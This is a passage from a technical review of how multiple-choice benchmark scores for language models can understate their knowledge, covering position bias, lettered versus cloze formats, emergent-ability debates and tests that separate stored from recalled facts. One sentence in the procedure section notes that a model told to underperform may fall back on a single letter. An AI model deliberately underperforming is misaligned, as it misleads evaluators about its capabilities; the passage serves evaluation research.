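| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 53 points |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31 points |

With easier distractors, the excess fell to 9 points for HyperCLOVA X Think and 2 points for EXAONE 4.0, although the lists had just as many options. Uncertainty therefore seems to matter more than the number of options, but it doesn't push every model towards the start of the list. The score of a fourth model, A.X-4.0, fell to 57% on the harder lists, yet it hardly favoured the first ten positions. The models answered with a number, so the experiment can't separate a preference for early positions from one for small numbers. It also used a single spelling task, which may not represent other subjects.

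The evidence on reasoning models is more reassuring but covers few hard questions. Ku concluded that eight reasoning models had no position bias, because shuffling the options didn't significantly change their scores on the law school admission test. An unchanged score is weak evidence for this, because a model that always picked A would also score about the same after a shuffle if the answer key stayed balanced. Ku's counts of the letters chosen are better evidence. They didn't differ significantly from an even spread, even for the two small models, which scored only 57% and 63% on the larger question set. The other six scored 93% to 99%, which left few uncertain questions on which a bias could appear.

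Ok and colleagues also tested three newer commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 535 MMLU questions with one-letter replies. A conservative test found no skew in any of them. GPT-6 Luna changed its answer on 21.0% of questions when the researchers reordered the options and on 16.8% when they repeated the same prompt. For the other two, reordering made about as much difference as repetition. A researcher who didn't repeat the prompt could easily mistake this ordinary variation for an effect of order.

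These results don't establish whether the newest reasoning models favour one answer position on questions they mostly get wrong. Ovcharov's choices-only results suggest that this varies by model, since DeepSeek V4 Pro strongly favoured B while Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost no preference. The model whose score is in dispute therefore needs its own test for position bias.

### A procedure and its cost

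1. Read the model's written answers and count how often it chose each letter. Compute the content-blind score from these counts and the key.
2. Ask every question in each rotation of its options, and once more in the original order.
3. Match the answers by the text of the option. Report the accuracy for each position of the right answer, the average over positions, and the share of questions on which the choice changed. Compare that share with the changes under repetition, using pairs of runs in both cases.
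4. If the letter probabilities are available, average each option's probability over the rotations and score the most probable option.

It matters whether an evaluation reads the model's written answer or, as many do, takes the letter with the highest probability of being the first word of the reply. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that the two methods disagreed on 57% of MMLU questions for Gemma 7B. The model scored 30.2% by first-word probability and 50.8% by its written answers, which also showed much less position bias. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer", so the first word usually didn't show which option it had chosen.

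The first step needs no extra model calls. For 200 four-option questions, the full procedure takes 800 calls for the rotations and 200 for the repeats. With ten options the total rises to 2,200 calls, and with 100 options it is more practical to use a random selection of orders, as Lee and Son did. Options such as "both A and B" need rewriting before rotation, because they refer to positions that change. Confidence intervals should treat all the answers to a question as one unit.

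Rotating the options can't remove cues in their wording or correct a misconception that leads to the same distractor in every order. It also can't show why a model favours one position. A model told to underperform may fall back on a single letter, and its letter counts could look just like those of a model that is guessing and strongly favours one letter.

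## Checking whether the question format hides what the model knows

A model with no position bias can still score 25% because it can't express its answers as letters. An evaluator can check for this by asking the same questions in a second format.

In the lettered format, the prompt lists all the options and the model replies with a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

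Borchmann (2025), in *ARC 'Challenge' Is Not That Challenging*, illustrates both formats with the question of how a pond differs from a lake. In the lettered version, "Ponds are smaller and shallower" stands at B, and the model only has to reply "B". In the cloze version, the evaluator scores each statement separately. Long answers then have a handicap, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole text. The usual remedy is to divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of characters. With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

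| Option | Characters | Log-probability | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponds have moving water | 24 | −12.0 | −0.50 |
| Ponds are smaller and shallower (right) | 32 | −14.4 | −0.45 |
| Ponds are not surrounded by land | 33 | −18.2 | −0.55 |

The correction changes the model's answer to the right option from "moving water", which was about 11 times as probable before the correction.

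Another correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after the bare word "Answer:". This measures how much the question raises the option's probability, which helps when the right answer has unusual wording. The choice of correction can decide whether a model appears to lack the knowledge. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a standard for testing language models, compares several corrections on OpenBookQA, a four-option science test. Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, scored 20.2% with no correction, 28.6% with the per-character correction and 40.4% with the "Answer:" correction. Researchers should choose the correction before seeing the scores so that they don't report the best of several tries.

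### Small models that can't answer by letter

Answering by letter takes an extra step. A model that has learned that the Earth's core is mostly iron must also find "iron" in the list and give the letter beside it. Researchers call this skill symbol binding.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Each prompt included five worked examples. On ARC Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions, eight of the models scored between 24.0% and 27.5% in the lettered format and between 63.4% and 80.6% in the cloze format. The table shows some of the 15 models. Most of the names give the number of parameters in billions.

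| Model | ARC Easy, lettered | ARC Easy, cloze | MMLU, lettered | MMLU, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 24.0% | 63.4% | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| Pythia-6.7B | 24.9% | 72.6% | 25.4% | 37.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 42.1% |
| OLMo-7B | 27.0% | 78.9% | 28.3% | 40.5% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 83.6% | 81.5% | 54.4% | 42.4% |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 69.6% | 75.3% | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7% | 89.6% | 79.8% | 60.7% |

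Falcon-7B's score on ARC Easy when answering by letter would pass the equivalence test described earlier, because its 90% interval on 1,000 questions (23.0% to 27.6%) is entirely within 3 points of chance. So a model can pass a test for chance-level performance even when it knows most of the answers.

Falcon-7B scored 69.8% in the cloze format even with the "Answer:" correction, which removes most of the advantage that true statements can have from being more natural text than false ones. The cloze scores therefore probably don't come from the options alone.

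A model's size doesn't fully determine whether it can answer by letter, since StableLM2-1.6B could and Falcon-7B couldn't. Training also matters. OLMo-7B-0424, a later version of OLMo-7B, scores only two points higher on MMLU in the cloze format but 26 points higher in the lettered format. Someone who saw only the lettered scores would conclude that the later model had learned far more about MMLU's subjects. Gu and colleagues also tracked this model during training and found that its lettered score on MMLU stayed at chance until it had processed about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while its cloze score was already informative. The lettered score then overtook the cloze score, which levelled off.

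*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became retrievable in different tasks and found a similar order. Facts became retrievable through sentence completion at 70,000 training steps, open questions at 85,000 and multiple choice at 99,000. Multiple choice with a negated question took until 868,000.

OLMES runs both formats and reports the better score. This is sensible for comparing models of different strength, but it slightly raises scores from guessing, as does picking the best of several prompts. On 200 four-option questions, the better of two independent guessed runs averages 26.7%, compared with 25% for a single run.

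### Strong models that need to see the options

The cloze format, which scores each option without showing the model the others, can also hide what a model knows. One ARC question asks which item most likely has the greatest mass, and one option is a puppy. A puppy is the right answer if the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not if one of them is a horse, so it can't be judged without seeing them. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort the questions and estimates that 21% of those in ARC Easy and 31% of those in the harder ARC Challenge are hard to answer without comparing options.

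Showing all the options together made a large difference on these tests and on SIQA, which has three-option questions about social situations:

| Test | Llama 3.1 70B, options scored separately | Llama 3.1 70B, options shown together | Qwen 2.5 72B, separately | Qwen 2.5 72B, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 84% | 98% | 83% | 99% |
| ARC Challenge | 64% | 93% | 63% | 95% |
| OpenBookQA | 48% | 89% | 47% | 96% |
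| SIQA | 52% | 76% | 63% | 81% |

When Qwen sees all the options together on OpenBookQA, it scores 96%, above the human score of 92%. Its score when it sees each option separately makes it seem to lack a lot of elementary science knowledge. Researchers had also cited the gap between models and people on SIQA as a sign that models lack social common sense, but most of that gap disappears when the models see all the options.

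Questions that need comparison probably don't explain the whole difference. If Llama 3.1 70B guessed on 31% of ARC Challenge and got 93% of the rest right, it would score about 72%, but it scored 64%. On OpenBookQA, the correction closes part of the gap. Gu and colleagues tested the closely related Llama 3 70B and measured 47.0% with separate options and no correction, 69.0% with the "Answer:" correction and 93.4% in the lettered format.

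Developers can publish scores from different formats without stating which one they used. In the preprint of the same paper, *In Case You Missed It*, Borchmann (2024) re-ran ARC Challenge on 12 models to infer which format their developers had used. Meta had reported 57.4% for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a rise of 35.5 points. When both models were tested in the same format, the rise was only 6.8 points with the options presented separately and 11.7 with them presented together.

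### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a model that puts 40% of its probability on the right one of four options. The model is right if the other 60% is spread evenly, because each distractor gets only 20%, but wrong if one distractor gets all 60%.

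A model's probabilities can therefore improve for a long time while its accuracy stays at 25%. Suppose the right option leads on a quarter of a test's questions, and on the others one distractor always gets 50%. On those others, the right option gets 10% in a small model, 25% in a larger one and 45% in a third. All three models score 25%. In a fourth model, the right option gets 50% and the distractor 45%, and accuracy jumps to 100%. (On a real test the questions would cross over at different sizes, so the rise would be more gradual.)

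Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much information this loses, using five families of models. On about 90% of ARC Challenge questions, the probability a model gave to the text of the right answer rose with the computing power used to train it, with a correlation above 0.75. That share fell to 40% when they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, and it fell further when they used accuracy instead.

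A rise in the right answer's plain-text probability is evidence of knowledge only if the probabilities of the wrong options rise less. Those also tended to rise with computing power, since a better model assigns a higher probability to all sensible answers. The right answer's probability relative to the other options is therefore a better measure. If the evaluator rotates the c options through every position, a model that ignores their content gives the right one an average probability of exactly 1/c, which serves as the baseline.

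### The debate over sudden jumps

These points are part of an older debate, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", tasks on which models perform at chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that many of these jumps might appear only because of all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy, since the same models improved gradually on smoother measures.

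Later work found that the choice of measure explains only part of the effect. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared accuracy with two smoother measures, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities). All three began to improve only once the model's error at predicting text fell below a threshold.

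Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggest that overall performance can stay flat as models grow because opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out. They split MMLU's questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models. As models grew, performance on the hardest questions first fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. Overall performance stayed roughly flat until both groups were improving, then rose sharply.

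One of the hardest questions asks in which direction heat "doesn't flow". Small models gave the right option an average probability of 18%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". They had apparently learned something about heat before they could handle the negation.

Wu and Lo defined a question's difficulty by how smaller models had scored on it, so some of the later rise on the hard questions could be regression to the mean. That can't explain why scores on the easy questions also rose. Position bias may also have made some questions look easy. In their example of an easy question, about support for the Social Security Act in 1935, small models gave 44% to A, 30% to B, 17% to C and 9% to D. The right answer was A, so a preference for early letters would produce the same pattern.

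The OLMo training curve suggests that some jumps have a simpler explanation: the model has learned to answer by letter. Until it does, every measure based on letters will stay flat, including the smooth ones, and then all of them will rise. A flat line in the lettered format is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning nothing about the subject.

### Reading the reply, reasoning and practice

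Even within the lettered format, the scoring method can hide knowledge. Of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested, Gemma 7B, the earlier example, had the largest gap between its score by first-word probability and its score by written answers. The gap was smaller where the two methods agreed more often. Llama 2 7B scored 34.9% by first-word probability and 43.1% by written answers, and the methods disagreed on 51% of questions. Mistral 7B, which usually began its reply with the letter, scored 53.2% and 53.6%, with disagreement on 10%. For a model that writes replies, it is better to score the written answer.

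Reasoning before answering can help with calculations and sometimes with recalling a fact, but it doesn't help every model. In Gu and colleagues' trials on MMLU, prompts that asked for reasoning raised the scores of models trained to follow instructions but slightly lowered those of base models.

A model's score can also depend on how much it has practised the format. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that one model may beat another just because its training included more tasks like the test. One proposed remedy is to train all the models on the task before testing them. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) did this with models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, to predict when models would start to score above chance without such training. MMLU has no formal training set, so the study trained the models on MMLU's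 test questions and evaluated them on a separate set. Training on those questions could teach a model some of the facts in dispute, so practising the format on an unrelated subject is a safer way to find out what the model already knows.

The question format can also affect tests of unlearning. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that further training restored accuracy when answers were scored by letter, but not when they were scored by answer text.

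### Asking for the answer without options

A third format shows no options and has the model write the answer itself. If a model scores 40% this way and can only guess on the questions it missed, it should score 55% on the four-option lettered version, which is the 40% plus a quarter of the other 60%. A much higher lettered score means the options helped by more than lucky guessing would, and a much lower one means the letters or the distractors made the model miss questions it could otherwise answer.

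*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* made this comparison with 25 models and 15 benchmarks by converting questions between the two formats. All the models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Reasoning models tended to score higher with options even after the adjustment for guessing. Small models tended to score lower with options, apparently because the distractors misled them. This is plausible because many of the converted questions used other models' wrong answers as distractors. The paper warns against treating a small model's poor multiple-choice score as evidence of a fundamental lack of capability. Its results cover only questions whose free answers a program could extract and check.

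For other questions, Chandak and colleagues recommend having a second language model judge whether the free answer matches a reference answer. They compared this with other methods on the hardest MATH problems, where software can verify the answers. They measured agreement using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Way of scoring Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with verified free answers |
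|---|---|
| Free answer matched to a reference by a small model | 0.97 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Lettered format | 0.26 |
| Cloze format | 0.07 |

The cloze format works for facts that a model can state in a few words, but it shows almost nothing about which multi-step problems the model can solve.

Asking for free-form answers also has limits, because many multiple-choice questions are too vague or have several right answers without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to remove more than half of their questions for these reasons. On the GPQA Diamond questions they kept, scores fell by over 20 points without the options, and the best model reached 60%. Some of that fall comes from losing lucky guesses, since guessing among four options on the other 40% would add ten points.

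### Choosing a second format and reading the result

1. Test whether the model can use letters at all. Give it lettered questions with the answer stated in the prompt. If it scores near 25% on these, its lettered scores say nothing about its knowledge.
2. For a base model, run the cloze format on questions with short, self-contained answers. Leave out items such as "none of the above", which make no sense alone.
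3. For a model that follows instructions, ask for free answers and match them to the key. If a question needs its list of options, keep the list, remove the letters and have the model write out its choice.
4. Fix the prompt and the correction in advance, and measure the new format's own no-knowledge baseline. For the cloze format, score the options without the question. For free answers it is usually close to zero, but not for yes-or-no questions.
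5. Compare the formats question by question as well as in total.

| Lettered score | Score in the second format | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| At chance | Clearly above its baseline | The model has some of the knowledge, and the lettered test missed it |
| At chance | At its baseline | The facts are missing, or the model can't retrieve them in either format |
| Clearly above chance | At its baseline | The options give answers away, or the model recognises answers that it can't produce |

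The first row doesn't always mean that the letters caused the problem. Suppose the model that scored 56 out of 200 also gets 20 free answers right. A model that knew those 20 answers and guessed on the other 180 would average 65 on the lettered test, but it would score 56 or lower about 7% of the time. The lettered test may therefore have been too noisy to detect so little knowledge, whereas free answers can reveal it because lucky guesses are so rare. Individual questions can help distinguish noise from a format problem. If the model writes "Oasis" when asked freely but repeatedly picks another band from the list, the lettered format is hiding a fact that the model can produce.

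## Telling a missing fact from one the model fails to retrieve

A model can fail a question in both multiple-choice and free-answer form and still have the fact stored. Calderon and colleagues test for this by giving the model the text in which the fact appeared, cut off just before the answer. If the model continues the text correctly, it has probably learned the fact.

### The five profiles of a fact

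Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from the openings of Wikipedia pages, which developers very likely include in training data. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Each fact comes with ten tasks:

| What the tasks measure | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Continue the passage | The page's opening, cut off just before Paterson's name |
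| Storage | Answer a question after the passage | The same opening, then a question asking for the bassist's name |
| Recall | Two direct questions, worded differently | Who was the bassist who formed Love and Money with them? |
| Recall | Two reverse questions, worded differently | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with them? |
| Recognition | The four recall questions with options | Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham or Stuart Kerr |

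Thirteen models did each task eight times, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also graded all the replies. A task's grade, g, is the share of right answers among the replies that were clearly right or wrong. A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tasks (E). It counts as known if g is above 0.5 on all four recall questions (Q):

$$\text{encoded: } \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5$$

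The models did the storage tasks without reasoning, which gave them less chance to work the answer out. They answered the recall questions both with and without reasoning. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

| Profile | What the model does with the Bobby Paterson fact |
|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Can't continue the passage or answer all the questions, even with reasoning |
| Recall failure | Continues the passage with "Bobby Paterson", but can't answer all the questions even with reasoning |
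| Recall with reasoning | Continues the passage, but answers all the questions only with reasoning |
| Direct recall | Continues the passage and answers all the questions without reasoning |
| Inference without encoding | Can't continue the passage, but works out the answers by reasoning |

Suppose a model writes "Bobby Paterson" in six of its eight continuations, so the fact is encoded. Without reasoning, it names the bassist in seven of eight replies to each direct question but the band in only two of eight replies to each reverse question, so the fact is not directly known. If, with reasoning, it answers each reverse question correctly in six of eight replies and each direct question in more than half, the profile is recall with reasoning.

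### What the models stored and what they recalled

The table gives the share of facts in each profile for some of the models.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with reasoning | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% | 0.5% |
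| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% and 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 34% and 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them. With reasoning, these shares fell to 12% and 11%.

Some of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact needs one success to count as encoded but four to count as known. A model that passed each task independently with 90% probability would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. Real results for the same fact aren't independent, but the definitions still make the failures look more complete than they are. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 passed the direct questions on 83% and the reverse ones on 74% (from the first section), but passed all four questions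 on only 65%. It therefore failed in at least one direction on 35%, but in both directions on only about 17 + 26 − 35 = 8%.

Direct recall improved with size in the Gemma models. The one-billion-parameter model directly recalled 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the larger models recalled 24%, 37% and 47%, though the 27-billion-parameter model still couldn't directly recall 53% of what it had stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude from these models that making a model larger improves what it stores but doesn't necessarily improve recall. Recall failures did rise from 13% of all facts at one billion parameters to 32% at 27 billion, but a model can have a recall failure only on a fact it has encoded, and the larger models had encoded far more.

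Rarity reduced recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Someone who tested it only with free-response questions could easily conclude that it had never learned many of the rare facts.

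A model might infer the answer from the passage instead of recalling it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and Gemma 3 1B could complete only about 14% of the passages, so most answers aren't obvious from the text. But a stronger model might infer more, just as stronger models found cues that Haiku had missed in the Ukrainian judges' exam. Encoding rates stayed high when the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, which makes lucky guesses an unlikely explanation, but a model could also make the same correct inference every time. Passages about events after a model's training would give a baseline for how often it infers the answer, because it can't have memorised them.

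### How reasoning helps recall

Reasoning let GPT-5 answer all four questions for 64% of the facts it had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with 17% of the facts it hadn't encoded. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of encoded facts and less than 20% of unencoded ones.

The difference suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has stored. If models were deriving the answers from other facts, it should matter less whether they had encoded the answer itself. It would still matter somewhat, because a model that never learned who founded Love and Money probably lacks related facts too.

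Reasoning can also make answers more varied, which gives a model more chances to be right by luck. But the models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently across their eight tries, which extra variety can't explain. The Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, were right at least once on more questions but consistently right on fewer, so varied guessing may explain much of their gain.

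*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examines why reasoning helps by comparing the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In another test, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. On 1,000 short factual questions, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the repeated phrase and 27.9% with real reasoning. Extra computation seems to account for most of the gain on a single try, but real reasoning kept an advantage when the model had many tries.

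The content of the reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact by bringing up related ones. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning but correctly named Birendra after listing the kings in order. With reasoning off, it also answered correctly when the prompt included that list with the tenth king removed, but it answered wrongly when the prompt contained meaningless text of similar length. This is arguably closer to reciting a sequence than to remembering a single fact, so the line between recall and inference isn't always clear.

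Related facts can also mislead the model when it recalls them incorrectly. The final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce more wrong facts and more wrong answers, but a gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

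Turning reasoning on may not reveal everything a model has stored. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that by default reasoning models recall facts less well than they can. Explicitly telling them to think step by step helped, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. If reasoning raises a near-chance score on single-fact questions, the model had probably stored some of the facts. On questions that need a calculation, the higher score may only mean that the model did the calculation properly.

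### What this means for multiple choice

Showing the options removes much of the recall problem, and the clearest evidence comes from reversed questions. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Their experiment used invented celebrities, as Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. After training on sentences like one that named Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time", a model given only the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random word.

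This could mean that models store such facts in only one direction. Yet Calderon and colleagues found that the disadvantage of reversed questions disappeared when the models saw four options. They take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions. A simpler possibility is that the models learned only one direction, but once "Love and Money" appears in the list, they can check who its bassist was. Under either explanation, a model can use a stored fact to answer a multiple-choice question even if it can't produce that fact in a free answer.

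Models also learn to judge whether a proposed answer is right before they can produce the answer themselves. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found this in *The Future of Facts* when they taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

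The same order appeared in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers tested on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. When little had been written about a fact, the models could neither judge a proposed answer nor produce the right one. With more coverage they could judge an answer but not produce it, and with still more they could do both. If the ability to judge a proposed answer predicts the ability to choose from a list, a near-chance multiple-choice score suggests that the model has barely learned the facts, if at all.

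Free recall can also decline without a drop in multiple-choice scores. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), further training on a specialist subject lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of free-answer trivia questions, from 65.0% to 44.0%. Scores on MMLU and a medical multiple-choice test stayed stable or rose slightly. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison doesn't show that the model could still recognise the trivia answers it had stopped producing.

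A small formula shows how much stored knowledge a near-chance score allows. Let s be the share of facts a model has stored and r the probability that it picks the right option when it has the fact. If it guesses evenly among four options on everything else, then

$$\text{accuracy} = rs + \frac{1-s}{4} = \frac{1}{4} + \left(r - \frac{1}{4}\right)s.$$

Suppose the model's true accuracy is 28%. If it recognises stored facts 95% of the time, it has stored about 4% of them. If it recognises them 60% of the time, it has stored about 9%. It could have stored 60% of the facts only if it recognised them 30% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. A near-chance score is therefore good evidence of missing facts once other checks show that the model can handle the format and doesn't favour particular distractors.

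A single wrong answer is much weaker evidence. Suppose a model has stored 95% of the facts, as GPT-5 had on WikiProfile, and recognises them 95% of the time. It gets 0.95 × 5% = 4.75% of all questions wrong despite having the fact. If it guesses among four options when it lacks the fact, it gets another 0.05 × 75% = 3.75% wrong. More than half of its errors are then on facts it has stored. But this model would score 91.5% overall, so it couldn't be a model with a near-chance score.

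Recognition can also be unreliable when facts change. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both as correct. A test that lists the outdated answer as a distractor could therefore underestimate what a model knows.

### Near misses and gaps

Comparing a model's free and multiple-choice answers to the same question can show which errors might be recall failures. *The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) makes this comparison for four open models on 2,256 questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. Rana calls a wrong free answer a near miss if the model picks the right option in at least three of four option orders, and a gap otherwise. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of wrong free answers in the three models with seven to nine billion parameters, but only 6% in Llama 3.2 1B.

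Luck explains little of the larger models' results. A model guessing at random each time would be right in at least three of four orders on only 5.1% of questions. But a near miss doesn't always mean the model has stored the fact. If a person has a Spanish name and only one listed country is Spanish-speaking, a model can pick that country in every order without knowing anything about the person. A model may also have stored a fact that shows up as a gap, because a model that always picks A is right in just one of the four orders.

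Rana then looked for signs of a near miss in the models' internal states and outputs. One measure was how highly a model ranked the right answer among all the candidates when it answered freely. The table shows how often each measure puts a randomly chosen near miss ahead of a randomly chosen gap, where chance is 50%.

| Measure | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Rank of the right answer in the internal state | 75% to 82% |
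| Rank of the right answer in the output probabilities | 77% to 82% |
| Model's confidence in its own reply | 49% to 66% |

In a near miss, the right answer was often a close runner-up. The output probabilities showed this about as well as the internal state did, so an evaluator who has the probabilities may not need to look inside the model. The models' confidence in their own answers was a poor guide.

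Rana also corrected 83% to 97% of the errors tested by altering the models' internal states late in the network. However, the same method made the models give a randomly chosen other answer 82% to 95% of the time, so forcing a model to give the right answer this way is no evidence that it knew the answer.

The first token of the answer is a smaller hint than a list of options. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models this token and let them continue. For answers of at least two tokens, the correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, while random first tokens lowered accuracy.

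The correct first token also narrows the possible answers. For example, a model asked to name a band has far fewer to choose from once it is given "Love". Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and that the model had given the same probability. The models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognised them. For most of the errors that the hint corrected, the models could also reach the right answer through their own reasoning. These results make recall failure a better explanation than lucky completion for many of the errors, though not all.

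### Reading knowledge from internal states

Researchers can also look for a fact in a model's internal states without relying on what it writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, trained a simple classifier to judge from these states whether a proposed answer was right. They measured knowledge of a question by pairing every right answer with every wrong one:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

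One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. This is confusing because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table compares four ways of scoring the candidates with Gemma 2 9B.

| Score | Top answer | K |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | BMW | 3/8 |
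| The same, adjusted for length | BMW | 2/8 |
| Probability of calling the answer correct when asked | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5/8 |
| Classifier reading the internal state | Volvo Buses | 8/8 |

A random ordering would average 4/8 and reach 8/8 one time in 15, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But the classifier also did better across about 1,700 questions and three models with seven to nine billion parameters. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

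On 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate, although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 tries. Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. With 60 wrong candidates, for instance, a random ordering would put the right answer first only 1.6% of the time.

A classifier might learn the facts from its training data instead of finding them in the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training and testing on different questions and removing overlapping facts. They trained the classifier mostly on questions the model could answer, with one right and one wrong answer to each. This made it harder for the classifier to succeed just by detecting whether the model was confident about a question.

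These precautions don't stop a classifier from learning a general shortcut, such as ranking answers higher when they share a word with the question. That would put both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones. The researchers removed questions that contained the full answer, but "Volvo B58" doesn't contain "Volvo Buses". The same shortcut could help with their questions about married couples who share a surname. Training a second classifier on only the text of the questions and answers would show how much such cues contribute.

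Hidden knowledge of this kind may matter less on multiple-choice tests. When Gekhman and colleagues had the classifier choose from each model's 1,000 answers, it chose correctly on 23.7% of questions. This rose to 32.0% when they added the right answer wherever it was missing. A multiple-choice test always includes the right answer, so the model doesn't have to generate it. Rana notes that on MMLU and ARC, other researchers found almost no gap between what internal states contain and what models answer.

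### Testing facts from outside Wikipedia

The encoding rates of 95% to 98% may not apply to expert questions. Even WikiProfile's rare facts come from an encyclopaedia that developers are likely to prioritise, and each question about them takes only one step to answer. A graduate-level question may depend on a sentence in a single paper, or on several facts and a calculation. Encoding failures could be much more common on tests with such questions, where near-chance scores tend to cause disputes.

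An evaluator can adapt the passage test to such questions. For each fact in dispute, they find a document that states it, cut the text just before the answer and ask the model to continue without reasoning. They do the same with similar passages published after the model's training ended, which give a no-knowledge baseline. Suppose the model completes 45% of the disputed passages and 15% of the later ones. With 15% as the baseline, the correction for guessing puts the stored share at

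$$\frac{0.45 - 0.15}{1 - 0.15} \approx 35\%.$$

The model would then have stored about a third of the facts, even if its lettered score was 25%. If it did no better on the disputed passages than on the later ones, the facts would probably be missing, or learned too weakly for a passage to help the model recall them. The evaluator should try more than one document for each fact, because the model may have learned it from a different text. Calderon and colleagues estimate that running all of WikiProfile on a frontier model costs about $500, so testing a few hundred facts should be affordable. An evaluator with access to the model's weights can also retrain it briefly and see how quickly the knowledge returns.

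## Testing knowledge that was removed or kept out of training

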